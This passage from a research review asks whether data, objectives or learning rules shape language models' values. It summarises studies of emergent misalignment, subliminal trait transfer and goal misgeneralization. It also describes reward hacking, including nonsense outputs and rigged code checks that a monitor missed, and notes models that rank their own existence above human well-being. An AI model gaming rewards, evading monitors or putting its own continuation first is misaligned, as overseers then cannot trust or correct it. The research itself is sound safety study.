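In all of these studies except Christian and colleagues', the added data and the tests covered much the same behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training can also change behavior that appears nowhere in the new data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for most new requests, but it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

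The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, but it is still a large change from a small dataset about one task.

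The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for flawed code for a harmless purpose, such as teaching. This did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the intent the examples imply, since an assistant seems malicious if it hides flaws in a stranger's code but not if it supplies them for a class. The requests are part of the data, so this result is compatible with the view that data determine a model's values. But it means that a few words of context in the requests can change what a model learns from thousands of examples.

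A possible explanation is that pretraining has already given the model a representation of a malicious character. Making that character more active would help the model fit the insecure code, but would also affect its answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that found such features inside models and could alter the misalignment by manipulating them. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training. However, that model answered every question with code, which made its misalignment harder to judge.

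Training on text about good AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. Good examples during fine-tuning seem to help more. Betley and colleagues cite work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples in a mixture were insecure code, and a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced it.

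### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Data evidently have a strong effect on a model's conduct, but it is hard to predict what a model will learn from a dataset by reading it. To measure this difficulty, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each for 16 kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery. They then gave leading language models a sample of the data and a description of the model, and asked them to predict which kinds would increase.

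Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher risk to a case in which misconduct increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system built for the task reached 0.80. It searched the whole dataset for harmful patterns and combined what it found with how common each kind of misconduct was in other training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. So a dataset's effect on misconduct is partly predictable, at least on multiple-choice tests after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. But reading the data may sometimes reveal little, since *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass between models through filtered lists of numbers.

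Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model. This supports the view that data matter most, but the datasets differed more than the models did. The datasets ranged from harmless astronomy questions to deliberately deceptive answers, while the models were all language models trained in broadly similar ways. The cheese experiment shows how much a model's history can matter when the data are ambiguous.

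These experiments show that data matter a great deal, but none of them varied the learning rule, so they don't show that learning rules matter little. Testing even the weak form of the claim would mean varying both the data and the learning rule. Li and colleagues' cheese conversations would suit such a test. An experimenter could train copies of one base model on the conversations, each with a different learning rule, and see whether they all come to favour the same things. Because the conversations fit several values equally well, each rule's implicit bias could affect the result.

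## Changing the training method while holding the data or reward fixed

Researchers have often trained language models on the same data or reward with different methods, and the resulting models sometimes express different values or behave differently. The learning rule may not be the cause, because switching methods usually also changes the objective or the source of the text the model learns from. The table compares four kinds of method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses.

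| Method | How it works | What differs from supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (such as PPO and GRPO) | The model writes responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely | Objective, source of data |
| Direct preference methods (DPO and SimPO) | Training makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones | Objective |
| On-policy distillation | The model writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model | Objective, source of data |
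| Evolution strategies | Training tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn more reward | Credit assignment, optimizer, objective, source of data |

Only evolution strategies do without backpropagation.

### Three methods, one set of preferences

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The study therefore measured the values the models endorsed in words, not their choices.

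Supervised fine-tuning came first and changed these stances quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive. The training method was the same, so the difference comes from the data.

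Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on preferences, using three methods with different objectives. PPO trains a reward model on the preferences and then uses reinforcement learning, so it also changes where the training text comes from. DPO and SimPO learn directly from the pairs of responses. With two standard preference datasets, the researchers found little change in stance. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style, not stance. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and labelled the supportive ones as preferred. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive stance.

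| Preference data and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (UltraFeedback), abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Standard (UltraFeedback), immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Standard (UltraFeedback), climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Contrasting pairs, immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

The same contrasting preferences produced a large shift with DPO, a modest one with SimPO and none with PPO, so the method mattered. But the standard data shifted some stances more than one would expect if, as claimed, those data barely matter. On immigration, SimPO moved the model slightly further with the standard data than with the contrasting pairs, although the two runs may not have started from the same fine-tuned model.

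Bhatia and colleagues think PPO moves stances so little because its objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. PPO moved stances further when they lowered β. However, DPO is derived from the same penalised reward, so in theory both methods should produce the same model with the same β. Much of the gap between 0.00 and 0.53 may therefore come from the choice of β, the quality of the reward model or the point at which training stopped. SimPO's objective does not refer to the starting model, and trains the model until the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. The researchers think this margin explains SimPO's modest shifts, but changing it made little difference.

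Later work offers some support for the importance of supervised fine-tuning. According to Bhatia and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the safety properties of Google's Gemini models.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Post-training can erase abilities that a model already had, and reinforcement learning usually erases less than supervised fine-tuning does. The methods differ in both objective and data source, and two studies traced most of this difference in forgetting to the data source.

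In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its responses on the new task had moved from the original ones, measured by KL divergence. A simple curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network and 71% in the language models.

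The small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose the digit is even, and the network initially assigns 40% probability to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. In the ideal case, it removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", which gives 80% and 20%. This is the closest always-correct distribution to the initial one, with a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the training examples always give "8" as the answer instead, supervised fine-tuning ends with 100% on "8", at a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

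Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this closest solution without an explicit penalty for moving away. Gradient descent on a linear model similarly ends at the solution nearest its starting weights. If the result carries over to language models, reinforcement learning would tend to preserve a model's existing preferences among responses that earn the same reward.

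However, supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage if it uses the right data. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The researchers also compared four methods on science questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses caused little forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, while the two that trained on fixed responses caused more.

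Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* by changing other parts of reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in almost every case. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, often learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.5 percentage points on arithmetic puzzles after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, but lost 36.4 on other tasks. When trained with GRPO instead, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing on the other tasks.

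Training on responses that the model had written before training began was not enough to prevent forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. Their tests of forgetting included two safety datasets, so they covered some conduct as well as knowledge, but the averages combine the two. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a comparable benefit when training models to reason more briefly. With the same objective, a model trained on responses it continually regenerated kept its accuracy, while a model trained on fixed batches lost much of its accuracy.

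The two main studies disagree about whether distance from the starting model explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two models moved almost equally far from the starting model by a different measure of distance, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

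Newer evidence suggests that the learning rate can matter more than the data source. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the data source, the objective and the learning rate separately. They trained a small model to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, either on text the teacher had written or on its own text. At the lower learning rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Training on its own text did not consistently prevent this drop, though it did help the small model generalise to harder arithmetic puzzles. Most of the forgetting in this experiment was therefore due to the learning rate, which is part of the optimizer and so of the learning rule.

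These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, because in distillation the teacher's probabilities set the target, whichever model writes the text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this argument about a related method. The model receives feedback on its own text, but the teacher determines what it learns from that feedback, so nothing draws it towards the closest solution. In the digit example, a teacher that strongly preferred "8" would pull the network towards "8" even if the network had written every answer itself.

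*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a teacher that is always right can cause forgetting. Suppose a model gives the highest-scoring of four answers, with "yes" and "yeah" scoring 1 and "no" and "nope" scoring 0.8. If it learns from a teacher to prefer "no" to "nope", their scores might become 1.3 and 0.3. The average score for a negative answer is still 0.8, but the model now says "no" where it used to say "yes". In the paper's simple linear model, supervised fine-tuning copies the teacher's preferences between wordings, which can cause the model to lose old abilities. Reinforcement learning doesn't copy them, because its reward depends only on meaning. If the teacher has no such preferences, the two methods no longer differ in this way.

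This research partly addresses Byrnes's worry that pretraining's influence will fade during long training on rewards. In several experiments, training on rewards preserved more of the original model than imitation did, but the runs were short and each covered a narrow task.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting weights can also change what a model learns from a dataset. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on only the numbers. The student sometimes began to name that animal as its favourite, but the effect depended on the two models having the same or very similar starting weights.

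A linear model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the teacher's weights then change to (1, 0). The trait is the teacher's output for the input (1, 0), which has risen from 0 to 1. The student is trained only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is also 1. Gradient descent takes the student to (0.5, 0.5), which raises its output for (1, 0) to 0.5, half the trait. If the student starts at (0, 2) instead, the same data, objective and learning rule take it to (−0.5, 1.5), and its output for (1, 0) moves away from the trait, from 0 to −0.5.

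What a model learns from the same data also depends on how training updates its weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with LoRA at different ranks. The rank determines how many weights LoRA adds, which limits how the model can change. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

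So the same data and objective produced different stated preferences, depending only on which changes to the weights were possible. This counts against the strong form of the claim, although LoRA arguably changes the architecture as much as the learning rule. At rank 32, wolves appeared in only 12.9% of answers when Nief and colleagues removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example, so the preference seems closer to a conditioned response than to a stable priority.

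Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a more serious trait, emergent misalignment. They induced it in teachers by training them on narrow sets of bad advice, then used harmless prompts to train students that started from the same original model. The students' training methods differed in objective and data source. The table shows how often Llama students gave misaligned answers in tests of medical and sports advice and critique. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

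| Training method | Broad everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Distillation on the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The data had a larger effect than the training method on how much misalignment passed to the student. Changing the prompts made a difference of 32 to 43 percentage points, although the maths set was more than six times larger, while changing the method made a difference of at most 14 points. Misalignment also passed to students that had written all their own training text, because the teacher still scored every token.

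In another experiment, the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. A Qwen teacher that had learned to give bad medical tutoring supervised a student on responses from a model trained to write bad sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts and 26.5% of sports summary prompts. The rates were similar, at 65.2% and 25.8%, when the tutoring teacher also supplied the responses. When Askin and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the rates were 5.0% and 19.5%.

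In distillation, the teacher's scores are part of the objective, so this result supports the view that data and objective matter together over the view that only the dataset matters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found spillover between related traits, so a student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher was given. Askin and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so it is unclear how much misalignment would pass to students if training could change all the weights.

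### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Evolution strategies come closest to replacing credit assignment in a large language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of a model, added small random noise to every weight, and scored each copy's responses. They then changed the weights by

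(α/*N*) Σₙ *Z*ₙ εₙ,

where εₙ is the noise added to copy *n*, *Z*ₙ is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeded the average, *N* is 30, and α is the learning rate. If copies with a higher value of some weight tend to earn more, that weight rises.

On arithmetic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.8% accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 55.1% with reinforcement learning. The two methods also produced different results when used to train the same model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close a response's length was to that of a short correct answer, so a few meaningless characters could earn as much as a correct word. Earning reward in ways the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

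Models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing nonsensical symbols when the KL penalty was weak or absent. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without a KL penalty, and Qiu and colleagues observed no hacking in four runs at each of two settings. These models also stayed closer to the original model, with average KL divergences of 0.27 and 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO.

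If this result holds up, it is a good counterexample to the strong form of the claim, at least for conduct, because the starting weights, prompts and reward were the same. But it comes from one model, one simple task and a handful of runs, and the two methods differed in more than credit assignment. GRPO explores by sampling different tokens, whereas evolution strategies used the most likely response from each noisy copy of the model, so the two methods learned from different text. Evolution strategies also maximise the average reward over nearby weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest this makes hacking harder because a hack that works only at particular weights gets little reward on average. If they are right, the difference comes partly from the objective. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a later comparison that also switched off GRPO's KL penalty, reports that the two methods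 reach similar accuracy by changing the model in different ways.

### The same reward with restricted updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept backpropagation and the reward but changed the optimizer step to restrict how the gradient could change the weights. They first trained a model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each gradient that lay along those directions. For example, if the only recorded direction is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

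The model had 3 billion parameters and learned from maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its score on problems without the loophole peaked at about 0.51 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With the restriction, the score after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. Two other changes to the optimization, penalising large gradients and favouring flatter regions of the loss, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

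The model still learned under the restriction, and its peak score was slightly higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the trusted directions came from clean examples, so the method had information about the intended task that ordinary reinforcement learning lacked. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and the model still eventually began to exploit the loophole with several trusted directions.

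Gradient routing changes credit assignment more literally, by controlling which weights learn from which examples. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to a language model. When a monitor flagged a response as reward hacking, the response kept its full reward, but only the second set learned from it. Both sets learned from all other responses. After training, the researchers removed the second set.

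They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to write both a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by writing a check that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by deleting one of the rules from the check, which the monitor missed. When the researchers subtracted reward for flagged responses, the model stopped using the first trick but used the second in about 26% of its responses. With gradient routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of responses before the researchers removed the second set of neurons, and almost never afterwards. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's in a version where cheating was impossible.

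The routed model also practised on ordinary coding problems that offered no way to cheat, which could have explained the improvement. Ward and colleagues therefore trained another model with the same practice and removed the same neurons afterwards, but let every response update both sets of neurons. This model solved the puzzles about as well as the routed model but hacked in roughly 22% of its responses, so the routed model hardly hacked because the flagged examples had been routed.

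*The Data Scaling Hypothesis* defines data broadly enough to include the monitor's labels, so by that definition gradient routing used more data than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But the reward penalty used labels from the same monitor and taught the model to cheat where the monitor could not detect it. The model learned different things from those labels depending on whether they changed its reward or determined which of its weights training could update.

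## Whether shared concepts bring shared goals

Most of the evidence that separately trained systems become alike concerns their concepts, but people mostly want to know about their goals. An argument from one to the other might go like this:

1. Capable systems that learn about the same world acquire the same concepts.
2. Human values are among those concepts.
3. A system that has the concept of human values will act on it.
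4. So capable systems will tend to share human goals, whatever learning rule trained them.

The surveys of trained models and the comparisons with brains partly support the claim about shared concepts, but they do not show that a system acts on the concepts it has.

### Identical representations, opposite choices

Suppose two agents represent every possible action by the same vector *z*, whose two entries give how much the action would help other people and how much it would hurt them. With *w* = (1, −1), the product *w*·*z* is the help minus the harm. One agent is kind and acts whenever *w*·*z* is positive. The other is cruel and acts whenever −*w*·*z* is positive. For *z* = (3, 1), *w*·*z* is 2, so only the kind agent acts. For *z* = (1, 3), *w*·*z* is −2, so only the cruel agent acts.

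RSA and CKA between these agents are exactly 1, Procrustes distance is 0, and every action has the same nearest neighbours in both. Yet the agents make opposite choices about every action for which *w*·*z* is not zero. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.99, each system lacked a feature that the other used. Here both agents have the same features, so a better measure of *z* would not reveal the difference. Recording the decisions would not reveal it either, because appending *w*·*z* to the kind agent's activity and −*w*·*z* to the cruel agent's makes the two sets of activity mirror images, and all these measures ignore reflections. An intervention does reveal it, because raising the harm entry makes the kind agent less likely to act and the cruel one more likely.

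If the vectors *z* are spread evenly in all directions, two agents whose weights *w* differ by an angle θ agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of actions. Two random directions in a large representation are nearly at right angles, so agents with the same concepts and random goals would agree about half the time.

In this example, gradient descent from *w* = (0, 0) would produce either agent, depending on whether training rewarded helping or hurting. The objective alone accounts for the difference, which fits the claim that data and objective, rather than the learning rule, determine values.

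One could object that the two agents do not share a concept. According to the theories Landau and Keren draw on, a state may not mean quite the same thing in two agents if it prompts one to help and the other to hurt. But this objection makes the first step of the argument harder to establish, because similarity scores do not measure how a system uses its states.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows exceptions. A very simple system might be unable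 to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

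The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving an agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis implies that shared concepts don't guarantee shared goals, but training might still usually produce the two together. Bostrom also expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that training on text can make a model give broadly human-like answers, although a model can give such answers without having human-like values.

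Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their present goals. Two systems could therefore behave alike for a long time without sharing any final goal, which makes it harder to infer shared goals from behaviour.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

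Experiments on goal misgeneralization show that training can produce a capable agent with an unintended goal even when every reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a coin experiment to explain the problem.

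Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's actor, which picks moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, although both had learned from the same rewards. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

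CoinRun is weaker evidence about shared concepts than it first appears, because an agent that ignores the coin may hardly represent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that at least had the information it needed. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

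A newer experiment with language models comes closer to separating what a model knows from what it chooses. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time, whereas without the biased training it got 82% right and chose A 26% of the time.

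Some models worked out the right number and still chose A. A judging model found that in 66% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at only 19%, so the true rate is uncertain.

Always choosing A is more of a habit than a goal, but it could override a moral preference. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. After the biased training, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single question asked 50 times, so it shows only that the effect can happen. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although they had the same data and reward. So what a model learned from ambiguous rewards depended on the model, and Mishra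 and colleagues conclude that size alone does not predict what a model will learn.

### When the data separate two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few training levels that distinguish the goals may not prevent this. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1. If the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal falls short of the best average score by at most α. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may therefore leave the wrong goal in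 place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to move through mazes. In two environments it had to find cheese, and in a third it had to collect keys and open chests. Ordinary training went wrong in the chest environment and one of the cheese environments unless about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, but 1% was enough in the other cheese environment. The researchers then chose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. With this method, 1% was also enough in one of the two harder environments. The method failed in some other cases, especially where the researchers could not estimate the best possible score well.

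Both methods updated the network with the same algorithm, PPO, but differed in which levels the agent saw, so the comparison is good evidence that better data can correct a goal. None of these studies varied the learning rule, so they provide little evidence about its effect. Shah and colleagues point out that when training is consistent with two goals, inductive biases usually make one of them much more likely, and the learning rule is one possible source of these biases.

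### Agreement before the decision

Language models may interpret a problem in the same way but disagree on what to do with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 16 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The figures here are average scores for pairs of the 14 smaller models on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two models' internal representations are.

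| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed, and the two largest models fitted this pattern. Pairs of models even had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). The study's explanation is that hard problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the text, which makes the models' internal activity more alike.

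The difference between hard and easy problems varied by subject. It was negligible for everyday situations (0.007) and reversed for mathematics, where the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The study suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly.

The drop after the decision matters more for goals, but the score of 0.274 may exaggerate it. The study placed the decision at the first layer from which a simple readout could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. That readout might detect only that a problem is hard. Later layers also prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, which could lower the score even if the models were about to give the same answer. All these tasks test reasoning, so the study shows that agreement about inputs need not extend to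 answers, but it doesn't show that the models have different goals.

There is also direct evidence that a model can represent what it is about to do separately from how to do it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a coding model that encode the next step of a task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied this encoding from one program into a program in another language, the model carried out the copied step in the new language's syntax up to 96% of the time. So an experimenter can change a model's immediate aim and leave its knowledge of programming intact, much as one can change *w* without changing *z*. But these are brief sub-goals taken from a prompt, and a stable value might be harder to separate from the rest of a model.

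### If human values are a natural concept

The best argument on the other side is that shared concepts make the right goal much easier to reach, even though a system can share our concepts without sharing our goals. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the idea of a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant to other things far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have almost no effect on anything at a distance, but the fact that it is a tree does. Any system with limited capacity that predicts the world well would benefit from using the concept of a tree, however it learned.

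Wentworth thinks human values may also be a natural concept, because the concept of a human surely is, and humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a network trained to predict the world would contain a simple encoding of human values. Later training on human feedback might then lead the network to use this encoding, because that would be an easy way to score well.

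He thought networks would probably learn the concept of human values but were unlikely to adopt it as a goal. Given a simple encoding of the concept, he put the chance that training would end up using it at 10–20%, and the chance for the whole path at about 10%. The feedback would have to be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the system to learn how people had collected it. Otherwise the system could do better by predicting what the raters would approve.

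Later evidence on whether models learn the concept is mixed. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that OLMo models have distinct but related internal directions for different moral foundations, although nobody had labelled the foundations in their training text. It did not test whether the directions share moral content or just emotional intensity.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker match with people. In 18 of 23 models, typical cases of care and typical cases of harm produced activity in similar directions, perhaps because both concern the same subject. People's ratings of how typical an action was of its moral category never correlated with the models' activity above 0.55. But each rating came from a single person, so noise probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

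In the same study, Li and colleagues trained models on 251,334 human moral judgements in two ways, one aimed at the verdicts and the other at the concepts. Direct preference optimization taught the models to give the right verdicts 69–78% of the time, but the similarity between their representations and the human judgements barely changed, with an RSA of about 0.05. The other method changed the models' internal activity so that actions people judge alike became more alike inside the model, without rewarding any answers. This raised RSA to between 0.24 and 0.28.

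The researchers then tried to trick the models into helping with harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacks worked 26.2% of the time before training, 37.6% after training on verdicts and 14.7% after training on representations. The verdict training shows that a model's moral verdicts can change a great deal while its moral concepts stay the same. But changing the concepts also changed behaviour, so the two are linked in real networks, as Wentworth's argument requires. Part of the improvement may just be caution, since the Qwen models also refused more harmless requests. However, training on shuffled labels produced only about a fifth of the improvement, so most of it depended on the human judgements.

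If human values have a simple encoding, developers could find it more easily and train a system to act on it with fewer examples. But this advantage applies equally to other goals. In the example of the kind and cruel agents, −*w* is exactly as simple as *w*, and a system that represents harm well enough to avoid it can use the same representation to cause it. Emergent misalignment may be a case of this, if fine-tuning activates a malicious character that the model could already represent.

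### Learning concepts and conduct together

The example of the two agents assumes that *w* can point in any direction. Pretraining on human text constrains it, because a language model learns its representations and its outputs from the same sentences. A model that understood kindness but always wrote the cruel reply would predict most text badly. Imitation is a better reason than natural abstractions to expect language models to learn human concepts and human conduct together. It also fits the close agreement between models and people that Huang and colleagues found in everyday dilemmas.

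But the text has many authors, and they do not share one *w*. The argument therefore holds only if later training also selects a decent character and keeps it, including in situations unlike anything in the text. Fine-tuning can select a bad character instead. In the invented world of shipping dispatchers, changing 2% of the later examples made a model mostly stop following its charter.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, as one would expect if shared text shapes values as well as concepts. But some models ranked their own existence above human well-being. It is unclear whether that came from the text or from later training, but either way, models that agree with each other may still disagree with people. The researchers also moved a model's preferences towards those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside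 the training examples. So pretraining does not permanently set these preferences.

### Moral facts

Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, expect any sufficiently capable mind to discover these truths and act on them. If they are right, shared goals would not depend on human text, a good reward or a brain-like learning rule. The argument holds only if moral truths exist, capable systems learn them, and knowing them motivates any system, however it was built.

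Bostrom disputes only the last of these. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could excel at prediction and planning but lack whatever ability full understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares normally about his future but is indifferent to any suffering on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

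Experiments cannot settle whether moral facts exist, and they provide only limited evidence about whether knowing them would motivate. The maths models that worked out one answer and chose another show that knowledge does not always direct choice, but a realist could reply that arithmetic is not the kind of knowledge that motivates. The growing similarity of larger models' preferences is also weak evidence for realism, because these models learned from overlapping text and would probably agree more even if there were no moral facts. A better test would compare capable systems that had learned from very different sources, including some with little human writing about morality. If they still came to make the same moral choices, realism would be one serious explanation.
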